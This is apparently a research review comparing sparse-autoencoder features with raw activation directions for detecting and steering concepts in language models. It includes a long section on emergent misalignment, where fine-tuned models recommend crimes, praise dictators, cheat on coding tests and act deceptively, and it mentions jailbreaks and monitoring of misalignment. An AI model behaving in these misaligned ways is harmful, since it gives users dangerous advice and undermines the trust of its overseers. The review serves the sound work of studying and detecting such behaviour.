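On real concepts, the probe is the safer detector. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared logistic regression probes with the difference in means on 17 concepts in six models, using the same layer and the same 400 training texts for both. The average AUC on new texts was 0.998 for the probes and 0.965 for the difference in means. In just over half of the 102 concept-model pairs, the difference in means already reached 0.99, so the probe could barely improve on it. In the 22 pairs where it fell below 0.95, the probe raised the AUC by an average of 0.119. Most of these 22 pairs involved a few concepts, including causation and the severity of a threat.

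### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose a concept adds 4 to the first coordinate of an activation, and an unrelated property, such as the length of the text, adds $n$ to both coordinates. The activation is $(4 + n, n)$ with the concept and $(n, n)$ without it. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels $n$, so $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector. But a steering vector of length 4 in that direction is about $(2.8, -2.8)$, which adds less of the concept than $(4, 0)$ would and also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is $(4, 0)$ if $n$ has the same average in both cases.

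*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the direction that represents a concept can differ from the direction that best reads it, even in a model that stores every concept linearly. An SAE feature reads a concept with its encoder vector and represents it with its decoder vector. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the decoder direction carries the feature's meaning, so a raw direction meant for steering should be compared with the decoder rather than the encoder.

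### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of both detecting and steering concepts. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept has a feature that is supposed to represent it. The researchers had a language model write texts with and without each concept, then used these texts to fit the raw directions at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

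In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while being pushed towards the concept. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 gives 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
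|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAE did worse at detection mostly because of its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored these and chose the feature that best separated the labelled texts, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still lower than the AUC of either raw direction, and barely higher than the 0.914 of a classifier based only on which words occur in the text.

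The same choice did not improve steering, which is expected given that Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that promote it. The linear probe was an extreme case, among the best detectors and the worst at steering.

The difference in means steered better than the SAE (0.239 against 0.165), but both scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the raw activations and scored more than twice as high, so the simpler methods' low scores come more from how they choose the direction than from using only one.

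### Scarce, unbalanced and shifted data

A probe on raw activations has little room for improvement when labelled text is plentiful, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoder features under harder conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They reasoned that a classifier built on a few meaningful features should need fewer examples and be less easily misled.

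"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tests SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main tests use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe is a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differ most between the two classes. The baselines are logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

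The researchers tested whether someone who already had the five standard methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose a method on validation data and scored only that method on the test data, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would overstate their performance. With full, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

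They then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In the tests with scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure still selected SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, so they often scored best on the validation data without being better on the test data.

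The last test used new texts that differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Across eight tasks, the SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The feature detects the English words and does not fire on the French phrase at all, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not specify a language.

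Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. When they let the SAE probe use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, it beat the standard raw methods, which used only the last token, on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. When the raw methods also included a probe that could draw on the whole text, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7 per cent. A post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that early results repeatedly looked promising for SAEs, but the gains disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline.

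The study undermines the inference that a feature will behave sensibly on new data because it is easy to interpret. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless, since even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a classifier only a little, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a concept that matters for safety, namely whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals). The training set also included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

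A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

For localisation, the most informative comparison is between a linear probe trained on the raw activation and one trained on the SAE's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction probe was significantly worse on the new prompts, even with no limit on the number of features. Some of the information the raw probe relied on was therefore in the SAE error, so no choice of features could recover it.

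Smith and colleagues do not establish why the SAE lacks a single feature for harmful intent. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the SAE correctly has no such feature. Alternatively, the concept may exist and the SAE failed to learn it. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged SAEs, because the researchers had first used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The raw probe might otherwise have learned these differences.

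This and the other negative results led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. The team did not abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

### Attempts to close the gap

The steering gap has since narrowed, mainly because researchers have become better at choosing features. In 2025, Arad and colleagues used output scores to improve SAE results on AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) went further by replacing the automatic labels altogether.

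They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature fired in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They dropped rare tags and features with negligible output scores, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. For comparison, 100 random features with their public labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

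Simpler labels explain part of the gain, since prompting also scored higher with the forum tags. But when rated only on whether the concept was present, the features nearly caught up with prompting, so the labels also described what the features do more accurately. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

The result still does not show that SAEs steer better than raw directions. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score and the other raw baselines from the original study, which used different concepts, and did not refit a difference in means to the forum tags. They also started from features and kept the ones that matched some tag well. A user who needs to steer towards a particular concept cannot select this way, because the dictionary may have no good feature for it.

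Methods that use raw activations have improved too. Shafran and colleagues, whose method divides the activation space into regions, steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by moving activations towards the centre of a region. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE features, typically with about twice the score for coherence and match to the concept. Like SAEs, the method needs no labelled examples. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* that, in robot control, a method using several raw directions beat both the difference in means and SAE steering.

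Successful steering can also degrade abilities that a concept score does not measure. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several general benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. In research, a successful intervention at least confirms that the label describes an effect of the feature.

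### How closely features match raw directions

If a dictionary had one feature for each concept, each feature's decoder direction should nearly coincide with the concept's raw difference-in-means direction. Henry reports that, across 17 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the closest single Gemma Scope feature had a cosine similarity of between 0.51 and 0.84 with the raw direction. Squaring these similarities shows that 26 to 71 per cent of the raw direction's squared length lies along the feature.

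Some of the mismatch comes from noise. Henry estimated each raw direction from 250 pairs of sentences, which is too few for this model. Estimates from the two halves of the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. If the noise in the halves is independent, a direction estimated from all 250 pairs should have an average similarity of about 0.93 with the direction that unlimited data would give. Noise alone would therefore lower a perfect match only to about 0.93, well above the values Henry found.

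The remaining mismatch could come from a flaw in either the feature or the difference in means. Feature splitting would leave each feature with only part of the concept. But in the complaints example, even a feature that captured complaints perfectly would have a similarity of only 0.71 with the difference in means, because that direction also contains exclamation marks. A low similarity therefore does not show which of the two describes the concept better.

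Liu and colleagues found signs of splitting when they compared features with the directions of linear probes. Similarity to the probe directions fell roughly exponentially down their rankings, so almost all the best-aligned features were near the top, but a few low-ranked features were also closely aligned. A researcher with a raw direction can find such features by searching the dictionary for decoder directions close to it.

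### Searching for concepts nobody has labelled

In all these comparisons, the researcher names the concept in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains the negative results, and that SAEs are useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't named, such as the properties of a headline that make people click on it. A probe can't find those properties, because training it requires labels and nobody knows yet what to label.

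Their best-tested example is an earlier study by Movva and colleagues, which trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) and selected the features that predicted an outcome such as the number of clicks. A language model then turned each selected feature into a hypothesis in plain words. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including topic models and asking a language model for hypotheses directly, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

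The other main example is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that it was planning ahead. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that the model was representing that word.

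Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature for questions in headlines fires on only half of the questions. It is a poor detector, but it is good enough to give someone the idea of looking at questions. They can then mark every headline directly and test the idea without the SAE.

This account is a convincing explanation of why the same tool can fail one test and pass another, but it does not explain all the negative results. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection scores to information lost in the reconstruction, which explains why an SAE probe cannot beat a probe on raw activations when data is unlimited. With only two or ten examples, a simpler description of the activation could have helped more than the lost information hurt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it did not.

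The lost information also makes discovery harder. If the activations contain a signal of harmful intent that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, a search through the dictionary will not find all of it. A missing feature is worse than an unreliable one that suggests a false hypothesis, because later tests can reject the hypothesis but nothing in the procedure reveals that a feature is missing. Results on artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues, where most SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions, suggest that the gaps could be large.

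The negative studies themselves contain some direct evidence on discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at which features best separated human text from ChatGPT text, and found one with an AUC of 0.82 that fires mostly on punctuation. It led them to a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature pointed them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset wrongly labels as correct.

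In both cases, they later got the same result without an SAE, by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of text and seeing that it, too, responded most to punctuation. But the SAE features had already revealed the flaw, which made it easier to find again. A raw probe gives one direction that may mix several causes, while a list of features can show them separately. Smith and colleagues also thought they could have found their formatting problems without SAEs, given more time.

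The case for using SAEs for discovery is therefore strongest for analysing collections of text, where Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with real alternatives. For finding components inside a model, the evidence is mostly case studies without a competing method. Other methods can also produce lists of unlabelled candidates, as the regions of Shafran and colleagues do. When Shafran and colleagues examined how SAEs decompose individual activations, they could not directly interpret about 75 per cent of the active features from the context, so researchers must do a lot of sorting even when the list is useful.

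Features and raw directions work well in sequence. A researcher can first use features to find a candidate concept that nobody had thought to label, for example when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour unexpectedly, as in emergent misalignment. The researcher can then write texts with and without that concept, compute a raw direction from them, and check whether the direction detects and steers the concept better than the feature does.

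| Goal | Labels available | Cost | Reliability | Start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | Texts with and without it | Very low | High on similar text, but needs a test on shifted text | Raw direction (linear probe) |
| Steer towards a known concept | Texts with and without it | Low, plus tuning the strength | Modest, and usually below prompting | Raw direction (difference in means) |
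| Steer with a part that people can inspect | Enough to check the feature's label | Low with a public dictionary, but may harm other abilities | Good for some concepts, absent for others | Features chosen by their effect on the output |
| Find unwanted cues in a labelled dataset | The main label, but not the cue | Low with a public dictionary, plus time to read features | Good for finding suspects, which need checking | Both |
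| Find out which concepts lie behind a behaviour | Examples of the behaviour only | High if there is no public dictionary | Unknown share of concepts missed | Features, then a raw direction for each candidate |

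## One behaviour located both ways: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have looked for its source inside models using both SAE features and directions from raw activations, so the two approaches can be compared.

### The behaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material produced it. Since the teaching examples contained much the same flaws, the models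 must have learned from something besides the code.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found them in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

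### From two million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream in the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token, and they trained it on 136 billion tokens. They chose the base model because they expected the relevant concepts to have formed before fine-tuning. They used the same SAE for every version of the model so that each feature means the same thing in all of them.

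To rank the features, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged the increase in each feature's activation over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then ran a causal test on the 1,000 features with the largest average increases, about 0.05 per cent of the dictionary.

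In that test, they steered GPT-4o with each feature in turn, at 0.4 times the activations' typical length. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths to find the strongest setting that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. This left ten features. Steering with them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned models safer.

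The feature with the strongest effect was only tenth in the original ranking, and five of the ten were below 250th. Inspecting only the nine largest increases would have missed all ten.

### What the features represent

Wang and colleagues labelled the ten features using the texts that activate them and the words they promote. Feature 10, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and promotes words about killing and attacks. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. In chat data it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93.

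Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or mockery, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The features also affect different behaviours. Amplifying the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with any single feature, so the misalignment probably has several components.

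The toxic persona feature also suggests why fine-tuning on narrow wrong advice changes a model's behaviour more broadly. Adding only this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting the wrong advice in every dataset and worse at predicting nearly all the correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the feature, which also brings out the persona's other behaviour, although the exact process remains unclear.

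### Using the toxic persona feature as a detector

The increase in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had ranked features by their increase in nine of those misaligned models. Mixing correct and incorrect training data provided a better test. The feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

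Feature 10 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests. But the feature was not very active in models that gave some harmful and often incoherent answers after fine-tuning on human-written data. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, so low activity in feature 10 does not guarantee that a model is safe.

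A detector is most useful when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong, so the researchers repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 test prompts. The four most influential features still ranked between 45th and 73rd. But a researcher would still need a way to elicit and grade the behaviour to find out which features on such a list affect it.

Ranking by increases also left out features that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the 1,000 largest decreases. The feature that fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each model reply, and also fires on practical, explanatory text. Amplifying it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. Many of the features that reduced misalignment when amplified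 caused little of it when suppressed in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, unlike the toxic persona feature, which drives it.

### Replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with public dictionaries. They fine-tuned each model on wrong medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice about the same subject. This comparison removes changes caused by the subject alone. The models trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, while the copies trained on correct advice did so less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

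Vetter and colleagues used labels to choose between 25 and 39 features per model from those that changed most. Amplifying them caused misalignment in a fifth of cases. The most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, fires on attempts to make the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Amplifying it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. The most effective features in the other three models produced them between 16 and 35 per cent of the time.

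In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same list of features with large changes. At their best strengths, the random features averaged 0.06 to 0.20 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. The size of a feature's change did not predict its steering effect in any model, so the labels helped identify the features with strong effects.

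Suppressing a feature that can cause misalignment did not always remove the misalignment. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, suppressing the strongest such feature failed to re-align the models across subjects. A feature may be able to produce a behaviour even if fine-tuning produced that behaviour through other features. Amplifying features that fine-tuning had weakened worked well, as it had in GPT-4o. In a Llama model fine-tuned on medical data, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

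### A shared direction in the raw activations

Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the same behaviour in 2025 without a dictionary. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they took a misaligned model and subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. The same method gave separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

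Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that this similarity depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while ablating the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

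Two directions can share a feature and still be nearly perpendicular, so this result is compatible with a toxic persona feature becoming more active after both code and advice fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning on advice changes three features by (1,3,0) and fine-tuning on code changes them by (1,0,3). The first feature rises equally in both cases, yet the cosine similarity is only 0.1. Wang and colleagues did find that insecure code activated the most distinctive mixture of their ten features. It is unknown whether this explains the results in Olmo, because Li and colleagues did not break their directions into features.

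A raw direction can also be used to find components of the model, such as attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed directions for three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They patched the output of each of 368 attention heads from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the direction. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure for all three versions.

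They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with random heads from the same layers for comparison.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
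| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads clearly matter, especially for the last two models, but the final test used only nine prompts. All the answer pairs came from the medical model, so the directions may partly reflect that model's style. Fine-tuning also changed the MLP blocks, which Haseeb and Tahir did not rank.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues' persona vector method, published by Anthropic in 2025, starts from a named trait instead of a misaligned model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector for "evil" is the difference between the model's mean activations under system prompts that ask for evil behaviour and under prompts that ask for the opposite. According to Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts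 models broadly along such vectors. Researchers can also use the vectors to monitor a trait or suppress it by steering.

Nadaf used a related method to test whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

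Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, nearly all of them coherent. But when Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third. The directions therefore seem necessary for the behaviour to develop in this model, but other parts of the model may help to produce it afterwards.

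Preventing misalignment also had a drawback, because the model no longer learned the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment.

How researchers suppress a direction during training also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) subtracted a persona direction while fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24 to 50 per cent in the 7B version. Their explanation, as Nadaf describes it, is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose fine-tuning would normally bring the activation along the direction to 3. If the researchers subtract 5, the model must produce 8 to reach the same value, and it still produces 8 when the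 subtraction stops. Nadaf instead set the activation along the direction to zero, so training does not push the model to produce a larger value.

### Comparing the two approaches

The table compares the three original investigations.

| | SAE features | Shared direction | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A dictionary, prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a grader | A misaligned model, with its answers sorted into aligned and misaligned | A description of the trait |
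| What it located | Ten features in one layer | A general direction, and others for specific kinds of misalignment | A direction for each named trait |
| Causal evidence | Steering both ways | Steering, and ablation in other misaligned models | Steering |
| What it explained | Which kinds of character and tone are involved, and why training might favour one | Why similar fine-tuning datasets have similar effects | How fine-tuning changes a chosen trait |
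| What it missed | Weakened features, at first, and anything in the SAE error | What the direction is made of | Traits that nobody thought to name |

The SAE gave the most detailed account, showing that sarcasm was involved without anyone having to guess it first. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with the SAE than with simpler methods, but they also acknowledge that this was an easy case. The behaviour was already known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant changes were likely to stand out. A raw direction is enough, on present evidence, for someone who mainly wants to induce or reduce the behaviour.

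The steering results do not show which approach locates the cause better. Steering with the best feature in Gemma 3 27B produced 62 per cent misaligned answers and steering with raw directions in Qwen2.5-14B produced 45 per cent, but the models, prompts and judges all differed. To suppress misalignment, Vetter and colleagues steered with features, while Nadaf removed raw directions. Steering can push an activation well past its normal value, so a larger drop in misalignment may come from a stronger intervention rather than a better choice of component.

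The studies also used different fine-tuning methods. Wang and colleagues changed all of GPT-4o's weights, while most of the studies on open models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The choice of method can change what there is to find inside the model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning, and only the LoRA version used the persona direction.

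Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that the cause is a "persona". Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. These results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with features or directions that are more active on some prompts than others.

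The behaviour is also sensitive to details of the data and the scoring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to re-align its models almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A fair comparison of features and raw directions would therefore need to use the same misaligned models, prompts and judge, and interventions of the same size.
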